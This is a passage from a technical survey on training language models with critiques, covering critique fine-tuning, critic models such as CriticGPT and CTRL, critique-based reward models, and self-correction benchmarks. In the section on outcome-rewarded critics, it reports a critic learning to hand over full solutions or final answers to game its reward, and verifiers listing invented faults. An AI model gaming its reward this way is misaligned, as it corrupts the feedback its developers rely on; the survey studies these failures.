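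The expert, Gemma 4 31B, had privileged information: the reference actions, the grading criteria and, on the customer-service tasks, the simulated customer's hidden instructions. It wrote its critiques in the student's voice, for example "I skipped the required verification before updating the reservation". The expert appears only in training. At test time the student works alone and isn't asked to critique itself, so the scores measure whether it acts better rather than its skill as a critic.

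Zeng and colleagues used two benchmarks. In the airline and retail parts of τ²-Bench, the agent serves a simulated customer under a written company policy, and in WebShop it has to find and buy a product that meets a request. The agent attempted each of the 60 τ²-Bench test tasks and 100 WebShop test tasks 16 times.

### What did the critiques add?

The table shows the percentage of successful attempts. "Action only" trains the student on the corrected action with the mistake deleted from the context. The last three columns keep the mistake in the context and differ in what the student learns to write after it.

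| Benchmark and student | Before training | Action only | Critique and correction | Critique | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ², Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 35.9 | 46.6 | 42.6 | 37.0 |
| τ², Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.7 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 49.3 |
| τ², Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 67.0 |
| τ², Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 54.6 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 55.9 |
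| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 59.2 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 58.0 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 59.6 | 61.0 | 60.4 | 57.9 |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 31.6 | 58.9 | 54.8 | 37.1 |

The full method beat corrected actions alone in all eight settings, by 8.4 points on average. Critiques alone also beat corrected actions alone in all eight, by 5.0 points on average. Adding corrections to the critiques raised scores by only about two more points.

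Without Nemotron's WebShop result, the 8.4-point average falls to 5.6 and the 5.0-point average falls to 3.1. The test sets are small and the table has no error bars, so a gap of one or two points in a single row means little, but the direction is the same in every row.

However, the critiques themselves contained information about the right action. One of the example critiques in the expert's WebShop instructions is "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color", which strongly implies that the next click should be on that color. The appendix also defines the critique as the expert's whole analysis, including the corrected action after the word "Instead", but according to the main text, the critique-only variant never trains on that action. Critiques also make the targets longer, and no variant tested equally long targets without useful content. The comparison shows that adding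 a sentence of explanation helps, but it is weaker evidence that an explanation can replace the correction.

Zeng and colleagues leave open why explaining an action should improve the next one. One plausible reason is that an explanation such as "I searched without the requested color" applies to every later search, while a corrected action, such as a search for a particular red shirt, fits only one moment. The trained agents made fewer of the mistakes that the expert could recognize. When the expert watched Nemotron on WebShop and replaced its wrong actions as they happened, replacements fell from 5.99 per attempt before training to 2.66 after. But the success rate with this help also fell, from 81% to 75%, so the remaining errors included more that the expert missed.

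### What does the expert need to know?

Removing the expert's privileged information lowered the three smaller students' scores on the τ² tasks by an average of 7.5 points. Replacing the detailed instructions on what counts as a mistake with a bare request had less effect. It lowered Gemma 4 E2B's score by 6.5 points but made no real difference to Nemotron's.

When the expert had no privileged information, its critiques and corrections together brought Gemma 4 E2B to 34.2% and E4B to 44.7%. Both students did better with only the corrected actions of an expert that had the information, reaching 35.9% and 49.7%. Nemotron did worse with the informed expert's corrections alone, scoring 52.1%, compared with 57.7% with the uninformed expert's critiques and corrections.

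The expert can be the same model that is being trained. Gemma 4 31B criticized its own attempts with access to the privileged information, and training on the critiques and corrected actions raised its success rate by 4.3 points on τ² and 7.9 on WebShop. Corrected actions alone gave much of that gain, and the critiques added 2.7 points on τ² and 1.4 on WebShop.

### Would it be better to copy the expert?

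A simpler way to use an expert is to have it do the tasks and train the student on the expert's whole attempts. On τ², this worked better than CAFT for two of the three smaller students. Gemma 4 E2B reached 50.4%, compared with 46.6% for CAFT, and E4B reached 53.8%, compared with 52.1%. Nemotron did better with CAFT, reaching 60.3% compared with 53.3%.

On WebShop, copying the expert lowered all three students' success rates to between 15% and 19%, although the expert succeeded 53.1% of the time. The students tended to keep searching until they ran out of turns, without buying anything. Zeng and colleagues suggest that they had picked up the expert's way of exploring without learning when to stop. CAFT avoids this because its examples start from the student's own attempts.

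An equal mixture of expert attempts and CAFT examples did better on τ² than either source alone for E2B (53.7%) and E4B (60.1%), but it lowered Nemotron's score to 56.0%. A second round of CAFT, on fresh attempts by the trained student, added 5.3 points on average on WebShop. On τ² it raised the two small Gemma models' scores slightly and lowered the largest one's by four points.

In a single case study, Nemotron then went through reinforcement learning on the τ² tasks. Starting from the CAFT model led to scores about 5 points higher on held-out tasks than starting from the original model. Starting from the copy of the expert led to higher rewards on the training tasks but no advantage on held-out ones.

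### Critiques as the only target

Critique Fine-Tuning (CFT) had used critiques as the only training target in mathematics a year earlier. Weston's forward prediction similarly trained a model to predict a simulated teacher's replies, and Song and colleagues add feedback prediction as an extra objective in reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues took 50,000 questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational and quiz websites, and had GPT-4o write critiques of the answers. They compared training on these critiques with three forms of imitation: training on the original answers, on 50,000 answers that GPT-4o judged correct, and on GPT-4o's own answers to the same questions. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

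| Model | Before training | Original answers | Answers judged correct | GPT-4o's answers | GPT-4o's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 16.1% | 21.8% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 20.2% | 38.2% | 36.8% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 35.1% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

Training on critiques beat the best form of imitation by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points. The fairest comparison is with training on GPT-4o's own answers, which uses the same questions and the same teacher. But that training left Qwen2.5-7B slightly worse than before, so part of the critiques' lead on that model may come from avoiding whatever harm the imitation did. A model that learns to write critiques doesn't have to give up its own way of writing solutions.

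The method worked with different sets of answers, a weaker critic and some faulty critiques. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, critiques of answers from two other mathematics datasets gave about 53% accuracy. Critiques of the model's own answers gave 55.1%, slightly less than the 57.1% from WebInstruct's answers, so the mistakes didn't have to be the model's own here. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the critic, accuracy was 52.0%, still above the 50.4% from imitating GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues checked 50 of GPT-4o's critiques by hand and found errors in about a fifth.

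Training took eight hours of processor time on H100 chips, not counting GPT-4o's work on the critiques. The model averaged 50.2% on five benchmarks, about the same as the 48.9% and 50.9% scored by two models that SimpleRL, a reinforcement learning project, had trained from the same starting point for 1,152 hours each. Such a large gain from so little training suggests that the model already had much of the ability and that the critiques helped bring it out.

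Wang and colleagues had the trained model check its own solutions and try again when it found a fault. It scored at most 77.9% on the MATH benchmark this way, compared with 80.2% when it answered directly. It often missed real errors or objected to correct solutions.

### Does learning to write critiques damage other abilities?

A model trained only to write critiques may start answering ordinary requests in the style of a critique. Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, call this format drift. They trained LLaMA-3.1-8B Instruct on Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o critiques and tested it on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions that a program can check. Its score fell from 76.9% to 55.6%. The model lost only about four points on a set of hard reasoning tasks and none on programming.

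Wang and colleagues started mainly from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and so have less of that ability to lose. The choice of starting model may also affect the gains in mathematics, where CFT does not always beat imitation. With LLaMA-3.3-70B as the teacher, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that the LLaMA student averaged 41.5% on five mathematics benchmarks when trained on critiques and 43.7% when trained on the teacher's answers. A second student, S1.1-3B, also did better with answers.

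Their alternative, Critique-Guided Distillation (CGD), moves the critique from the target to the context. The student answers a question, the teacher criticizes the answer and writes a refinement, and the student learns to produce the refinement:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x, y', c)\right]$$

Here *x* is the question, *y′* the student's answer, *c* the critique and *ŷ* the refinement. The target is the same kind of text as in ILF, but ILF removed the first answer and the comment from the input. (When Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-3 write the comment as well as the refinement, its summaries got worse.) At test time, the CGD student is given only the question.

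CGD raised the LLaMA student's average mathematics score to 46.9% and left its IFEval score almost unchanged at 76.1%. It was also less sensitive than CFT to the size of the training steps. Making them five times larger lowered CGD's score by 2.6 points and CFT's by 9.2.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the two methods were closer. CGD with an open 32-billion-parameter teacher averaged 49.0%, and the published CFT model, with GPT-4o as its teacher, averaged 48.9%. CFT with the same open teacher did worse, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper reports an average of 46.9% while the five scores it lists average 42.2%.

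### Does the content of the critique matter?

CGD might work merely because the training text signals that an answer needs improving. To test this, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained on about 10,000 problems, keeping the first answers and refinements the same and changing only the critique between them. The table shows the average accuracy of three training runs.

| Critique in the training text | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
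|---|---|---|---|
| About the student's actual error | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| The same generic text every time | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |
| Taken from an unrelated problem | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |

The order is the same on all three benchmarks, so the student evidently made some use of what the critiques contained. But the gains over generic text are small, amounting to two of the 40 questions on AMC 2023 and little more than one of the 30 on AIME 2024. On AMC, irrelevant critiques lowered the score by more than relevant ones raised it.

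*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests a critique against a right answer more directly. In ordinary on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own solutions and learns from the probability that a teacher model gives each token. The paper's method, CriticOPD, adds feedback when a solution is wrong. The teacher lists the errors with a short fix for each, and the student uses the list and the reference answer to rewrite its solution from the last error onward. The teacher then scores the new text with the same feedback in its context, and the student learns from those scores without the feedback in its own context.

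A Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 54.7% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with CriticOPD, compared with 50.1% with ordinary on-policy distillation. Removing the reference answer lowered the score by 0.85 points. Removing the critique, so that the student was given only the answer, lowered it by 5.9 points and made the method worse than ordinary distillation, probably because a student that has been given the answer can write it down without fixing the reasoning.

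Replacing both the critique and the answer with generic feedback lowered the score by only 1.46 points, so most of the 5.9-point gap reflects the harm done by the bare answer rather than the benefit of the explanation. The critique's specific content added a similarly small amount in CGD's test on MATH-500. Each variant was trained only once, and differences below half a point are within the usual variation between runs.

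CriticOPD also offers a reason why a teacher's critique may be more reliable than its correction, which is that a teacher can be misled by a mistake it is able to identify. The researchers had the teacher continue increasingly long portions of the student's wrong solutions, using problems the teacher could usually solve. Its success rate fell from 82% to 29%, and with the longest portions, half of its failures repeated the student's wrong answer. When they asked it to point out errors instead, between 73% and 81% of its objections were valid, however badly it did at continuing. They didn't measure how many errors it missed.

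*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) separates two parts of a critique, the quotation of the faulty text and the explanation of why it is wrong. It measured how a Qwen3-1.7B model's probabilities for its own solution changed when the model could see critiques written by GPT-5.2. The quotation concentrated the change on the error, while the explanation moved probability away from the faulty continuation. With the critique in view, words such as "Wait" and "However" became the most likely next token two to three times as often after errors as elsewhere. Showing the model the reference solution instead did not have this effect.

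### Explanations in the prompt

Mistakes and explanations can also appear in the prompt for a different question, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of prompt, each with eight worked examples. The first contained only right solutions, the second put a wrong solution before each right one, and the third added an explanation of each error. In one example, a box holds four bags of 20 cookies, and each cookie has 20 calories. The wrong solution divides by four instead of multiplying, and the explanation points this out.

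The prompts without explanations did better than those with them in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task, across seven models and four mathematics datasets. On the task of solving new problems, they scored 1.9 points higher on average. They also beat prompts of about the same length with 14 right solutions in more than 80% of cases, so the wrong solutions were useful in themselves.

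The models seemed able to work out the explanations without being shown any. Each model was asked to judge an answer and say why, and human experts rated its explanations on a scale from 0 to 2. Models shown only wrong and right solutions scored 0.98, those also shown explanations scored 1.01, and those shown only right solutions scored 0.68.

GPT-4 wrote the explanations, guided by the same examples that An and colleagues had used for LeMa. Leaving out nearly the same kind of explanation therefore hurt performance in training but improved it in a prompt. These results are compatible because training can draw a general lesson from thousands of explanations, whereas a prompt contains only eight, all about other problems, and the model has to infer how they apply to the current one. Alazraki and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work, so their result shouldn't be taken as evidence against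 CAFT or CFT.

Explanations did help in *FLEx* (Avsian, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which used them in prompts. The method groups a model's errors by similarity and picks a typical one from each group. A person explains each chosen error and rewrites the explanation until the model corrects its answer. GPT-4o mini then condenses the 4 to 11 successful explanations into general advice, which goes into every prompt. The table shows the average change in accuracy for 11 Gemma and Qwen models, compared with asking them to reason step by step.

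| Text added to the prompt | CounterBench (counterfactuals) | GSM8K | ReasonIF (instructions about how to reason) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of tested explanations | +8.7 | +1.6 | +12.0 |
| Tested explanations, not summarized | +2.2 | −6.0 | −2.3 |
| Summary of untested explanations | −2.5 | −8.3 | −0.5 |
| Summary of right solutions | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.3 |

In the second row, unsummarized explanations of other problems made the models worse at school mathematics, which is consistent with Alazraki and colleagues' results. The difference in the third row could be due to either testing or authorship, because GPT-4o mini wrote the untested explanations and people wrote the tested ones. Avsian and colleagues got their largest gains on tasks where models have to follow particular rules of interpretation or style, and only a small gain on GSM8K, where most of the models already did well.

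### When can an explanation tell a model something new?

In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) studied this question using explanations of right answers. They point out that a model may already know what an explanation contains, or be able to infer it from the examples. In one dataset, a model must decide whether a text about a baby implies that the baby is blonde. The explanation is "Not all babies are blonde", which teaches nothing to a model trained on a large part of the internet.

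They therefore invented a task that requires information no model could have learned beforehand. Each input is a list of 20 numbers, and the label depends on whether one number occurs more often than another. A code at the start of the list determines which two numbers to count. The explanation gives the code's meaning, for example that code 962 refers to 80 and 40 or to 17 and 27, depending on a second code. A RoBERTa classifier retrieved explanations from its training data and took them as input along with each new list.

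With 500 codes and ten training examples for each, RoBERTa scored about 62% without explanations and more than 98% with them. With ten times as many examples but no explanations, it reached only 87%. When there were just a few codes with many examples each, it learned the rule from the labels and did as well without explanations as with them.

The model also had to be able to recognize that an explanation was relevant to the new case. When Hase and Bansal removed the code that linked each list to its explanation, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%. Looking up human explanations brought no improvement on three real datasets. Earlier studies that trained models to write explanations of right answers hadn't improved the models' accuracy either.

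CAFT meets these conditions better than most other experiments. Its expert had information about the task that the students lacked, and the students lost much of their gain when the expert no longer had this advantage. The critiques addressed errors the students had made, and the reasons behind the critiques, such as a company's rule on verification, came up again in later tasks. In school mathematics, the rules are already familiar and the right solution usually reveals the error, which may be why adding explanations to a prompt helps so little there.

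Training on an explanation of a mistake is probably worth the effort of writing it when the reason for the mistake is hard to infer from the right answer and will matter again. For example, "I skipped the required verification" describes a mistake the model could repeat with other customers, whereas a corrected tool call contains one customer's reservation number. The explanation has to be correct, and a developer who trains the model to write explanations should include enough ordinary answers to keep it from writing critiques when it should be answering.

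## How are models trained to criticize, and can their critiques be trusted?

A critic model writes critiques for someone else to use, whereas the models in CAFT and Critique Fine-Tuning learned to write them to get better at the task itself. Developers train critics partly because RLHF depends on people judging outputs, and people struggle to judge a long program or a summary of a text they haven't read. The other reason is that a critic model, unlike the human annotators in ILF, can comment on as many outputs as its developer can pay for.

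### Helping people find flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, fine-tuned OpenAI models to criticize summaries that cover one aspect of a text. In one example, the task is to summarize the setting of a story about a quiet king named Steve. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. People wrote the training critiques, and the models learned to reproduce them by supervised fine-tuning, with the text and the summary masked from the loss.

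The researchers then asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques to read. People listed about 50% more faults when they had the critiques. Some of those faults could have been spurious, so other people wrote summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and recorded what it was. Readers found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the critiques from assisted readers valid, compared with 73% from unassisted readers, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest. However, most of the extra faults were minor, and the model's critiques were less helpful than critiques written by people.

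### Flaws that a model detects but does not mention

A critic helps only with the flaws it states. To estimate what it leaves out, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to a question and chose between them in two ways. The first method used the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer had flaws. The second used the model's written critiques, with a person judging how serious each one was. On summaries, the first method picked better answers, so the model had some information about quality that its critiques didn't convey. Larger models showed the same gap. On addition and reading-comprehension questions, however, the critiques did better. The researchers also point out that a model might recognize a style common in flawed answers without knowing of any particular flaw.

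In reasoning models, the chain of thought makes part of this gap visible. *RPCBench* (2026) gave seven such models requests for recommendations, some based on a false premise. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses, the reasoning identified a faulty premise but the final answer didn't. The written reasoning can also be incomplete. When *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning, the models sometimes still answered correctly without mentioning the mistake.

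### Planting bugs to train a critic

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a critic to write what a person would have written. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used reinforcement learning to go beyond that. The work had five steps:

1. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into a program written by ChatGPT and described the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
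2. They compared three model-written critiques of the program with their own description. They rated whether each critique caught the bug, whether it omitted anything serious, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how good it was overall.
3. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trained a GPT-4 model to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.
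5. When CriticGPT was in use, a search generated 28 critiques of each program and picked one by its score plus a bonus for every passage it criticized.

Inserting the bug gave the raters something definite to look for. They agreed with each other less about unmodified programs, and critics trained only on those did much worse. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed their bug in at least one of three tries, which kept the bugs from being too obvious.

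Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time on programs with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on programs with ChatGPT's own errors. The second figure is closer to real use, although it comes from errors that a person had already caught once. CriticGPT also found many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

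Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. CriticGPT produced fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than ChatGPT but many more than people did. Changing the bonus in the last step can reduce either missed bugs or invented ones, but reducing one increases the other, and McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance is best for training. People who started from CriticGPT's draft, and often deleted some of its comments, struck a better balance than the model could reach alone, with critiques that were about as complete as CriticGPT's but contained fewer invented bugs.

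CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters did so for only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% seems to cover answers rated flawless in general, so this selection may explain part of the difference. Nobody trained a model on the critic-assisted ratings to see whether it wrote better code, which was the final goal.

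### From experiment to everyday tool

By October 2025, OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from outside the company each day. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for practical use. The newer reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code. In their tests, a GPT-5 model caught more serious bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it had these abilities.

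They chose to miss some bugs in order to avoid false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want comments that maximize

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where each *C* is a cost. Suppose a missed bug costs an hour to deal with later, checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 50% chance of being right then saves 15 minutes on average, while one with a 20% chance loses nine.

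The priorities reverse when a critic supplies the reward for training another model. Trębacz and colleagues want this critic to catch as many mistakes as possible and can tolerate false alarms. It can also use information about the task that a reviewer of real code lacks. They therefore treat supplying rewards and reviewing real code as separate jobs, and warn that a single critic might fail at both.

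Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This shows that they found many of the comments worth acting on, but not how many were correct, since a programmer can act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. The post describes over-reliance as a serious risk, because a team may treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe.

### Rewarding a critique for its effect

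Human ratings are expensive, and raters can mistake a convincing critique for a correct one. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, avoid them with a method called CTRL, which rewards a critique according to what happens next. A generator model writes a program *y′* for problem *x*, the critic writes a critique *c*, and the generator writes a revision *y*. The reward *R*(*y*) is 1 if the revision passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts only the critic, $Q_\theta$, to maximize

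$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y'),\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y', c)}\left[R(y)\right]$$

while the generator π stays fixed. Training compares the rewards of several critiques of the same program.

At first, few critiques lead to a working revision, so a supervised stage comes before reinforcement learning. The model writes critiques with access to the test results and then learns to produce the same critiques without them.

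The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator. All figures are percentages of the whole set.

| Critic | Right after revision | Wrong programs made right | Right programs made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
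| CTRL, supervised stage only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, five rounds of critique | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

CTRL and GPT-4o fixed about the same number of programs in one round, but CTRL did better overall because it broke fewer correct ones. Only 7.88% of the programs were correct to begin with. The untrained critic broke 1.82% of all programs, or nearly a quarter of the correct ones, while CTRL broke 0.85%, or about a tenth of the correct ones. Five rounds with the untrained critic raised the share of correct programs to only 9.21%, so extra attempts alone can't explain CTRL's 16.24%.

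The critic also helped a stronger generator, GPT-4o, whose score on CodeContests rose from 20.61% to 25.45% over five rounds. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o did slightly better with the untrained critic than with CTRL. On the easier MBPP+ problems, CTRL changed either generator's score by about a point at most.

### What the tests leave out

Under this reward, a false critique can receive full marks. For example, a critic might wrongly flag the DVD price in Step 2 of the film problem. If the generator then rechecks everything and finds the missing $2,000, the critique gets a reward of 1. An accurate critique also gets no reward if the generator fails to act on it.

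Xie and colleagues' figures suggest that reinforcement learning taught the critic more about prompting good revisions than about recognizing errors. Training raised the F1 score for identifying failed programs from 41.3 to 45.0, but lowered it for passing programs from 95.5 to 93.2. *Critique-RL* (2025) calls the reward indirect and trains critics in two stages to teach them both to judge an answer and to give helpful feedback.

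Many tasks have no tests. For these, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses a judge model to supply the reward in one of three ways. The judge can rate the critique on its own, rate only the improvement in the answer, or read everything and assess whether the critique identified a real weakness that the revision then fixed. The third method should give no credit for the false remark about Step 2, if the judge detects that it is false.

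*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents. Its method, Caddie, interrupts an agent partway through a task, adds a critique and rewards the critic if the agent then succeeds. On questions that require combining facts from several supplied passages, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent succeeded 21.6% of the time alone, 23.3% with an untrained critic and 46.9% with a trained critic of the same size. The trained critic also raised the score of the far larger Kimi K3 from 38.6% to 51.0%. The benefit was less reliable on other tasks. On a web research benchmark, the same critic lowered a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate from 48.8% to 44.5%.

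When Polezhaev and colleagues tried the method on mathematics, after a few hundred training steps the critic increasingly wrote out whole solutions for the other model to copy instead of critiques. The reward encourages this, because a correct solution succeeds every time if the other model always copies it, and no hint can do better. The shortcut is harder but still possible in tasks where the agent must gather information. In two of their web research examples, the critic's advice consists of the final answer and a sentence supporting it.

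### Right verdicts for bad reasons

Critics can also work as reward models. A generative reward model reads two answers to a question, writes a critique comparing them and names the better one. Developers usually reward it only for naming the answer that people preferred, which it can do half the time by guessing. In one example, a model compared two explanations of the French Revolution, described both as factually correct and chose the first for its structure. A human reviewer also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors.

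Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' critiques with human ones to measure how often a correct verdict comes with a flawed critique. The share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a seven-billion-parameter reward model. A critique counted as flawed if it didn't match the human reviewer's main points, so these figures may include some critiques with sound objections that the reviewer hadn't thought of.

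Their method, RM-NLHF, adds the quality of the critique to the reward. GPT-5-mini extracts the main arguments from the model's critique and from the human one, leaving out nitpicks, and computes an F1 score for the overlap. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}[F_1 > 0.5] & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

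where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the critique. If the reviewer makes two points and the model makes two, of which one matches, F1 is exactly 0.5 and the critique earns no bonus.

GPT-5-mini judged critiques much more accurately when it could compare them with a human critique. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labeled by hand, it was right 86% of the time with that comparison and 49% of the time without it.

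Most preference data contain no human critiques. In the main experiment, only about 36,000 of 164,000 comparisons had them. A second model, called MetaRM, learns from those comparisons to predict the reward for the rest, using the question, the two answers and the model's critique. A fixed MetaRM becomes less accurate as training changes how the reward model writes, so the online version updates MetaRM at every step before using its predictions. In a test where half of the data had human critiques, the online version did about as well as using human critiques for all of it. Without MetaRM, giving the bonus only to the half with human critiques did worse than rewarding verdicts alone.

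Rewarding only the verdict also made the critiques more uniform. On the same validation set, the model trained that way used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 4,436 for the RM-NLHF model. It favored words such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while the RM-NLHF model favored words such as "unusable" and "incorrect". Wang and colleagues conclude that outcome-only training produces superficial, templated and nitpicking critiques. The word counts support "superficial" and "templated" better than "nitpicking", because they don't measure whether an objection is trivial. The RM-NLHF critiques were also more useful. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised programs using only the critiques, 87.2% passed the tests, compared with 82.3% for critiques from the outcome-only model.

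The gain in verdict accuracy is less certain. The paper reports an average of 64.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the critique reward, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, later trained both kinds of model on the same data. RM-NLHF averaged 66.3% against 65.9% for outcome-only training with one starting model, and 67.2% against 67.4% with another.

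Li and colleagues argue that a single similarity score wastes most of what a human critique contains. In their method, one model learns from human critiques to list the points a good critique of a given comparison should make. A second model marks each point as covered, missing or wrong. These marks determine the reward and guide a new attempt when every verdict in a group is wrong. This method raised the averages to 69.2% and 70.3%. With the second starting model, removing the critique part of the reward increased the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17% to 26%.

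### Invented faults and missed ones

A critic can learn to invent faults even when its scores are accurate. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the problems in a mathematical proof and grade it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the reward depended on how close the grade was to an expert's. A verifier could therefore receive the full reward for grading a bad proof correctly, even if the problems it listed didn't exist.

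Their remedy was a meta-verifier, which checks whether the problems the verifier lists are real and justify its grade. Multiplying the meta-verifier's score into the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the grades less accurate. Some of that gain may have come from the verifier learning to satisfy this particular meta-verifier. However, Shao and colleagues report that automatic labels built on these checks agreed well with experts' judgments.

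Similar checks are possible in RM-NLHF and CriticGPT, where a model's critique can be compared with a human critique or a known bug during training. In use, there is usually nothing to compare a critique with, and the model that receives it may simply comply. In one case from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model correctly answered 17 to a geometry problem about circles. A reviewer model rejected the answer by citing an irrelevant theorem about triangles, and the first model changed its answer to 7.

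Critics also approve wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), they did this more often than they made up objections to right answers, in every pairing of models. In at least 85% of the mistaken approvals, the critic had accepted the other model's framing of the problem without checking it.

A critic that has followed the work from the beginning may be especially prone to this. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system of AI agents that attempts open mathematical problems, used one critic that remembered earlier drafts and a fresh one that didn't. On one problem, the critic with memory accepted seven versions of an incomplete proof, and the fresh critic rejected all of them. The critics stopped wrong proofs on almost all the problems, but they passed one that human referees later rejected. They also rejected another proof at every stage, although the referees judged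 it correct apart from minor revisions.

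## Can a model be trained to correct itself without outside feedback?

A critic model can be wrong or unavailable, so a model that could check its own work would be useful. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. The model can revise its answer but gets no test result, tool output, human comment or other new information, so it has to decide for itself whether the answer needs changing. A user who says that $450,000 is the wrong answer to the film problem has given outside feedback, even without saying why. Training may still use reference answers, as long as the finished model works without them.

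### Early hopes and leaked answers

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a single model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds and without any training. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, but no model gained more than 0.2 points in school mathematics. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics solutions was that everything looked good. The gain was more than five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

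Other early methods had reported larger gains on reasoning tasks. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that two of them, RCI and Reflexion, used the right answer to decide when to stop revising. The model never revises a first answer that is right, so revision can't make it wrong. They tested revision with and without this help on GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about common sense) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts).

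| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised, stopping once right | Revised once, no help | Revised twice, no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
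| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

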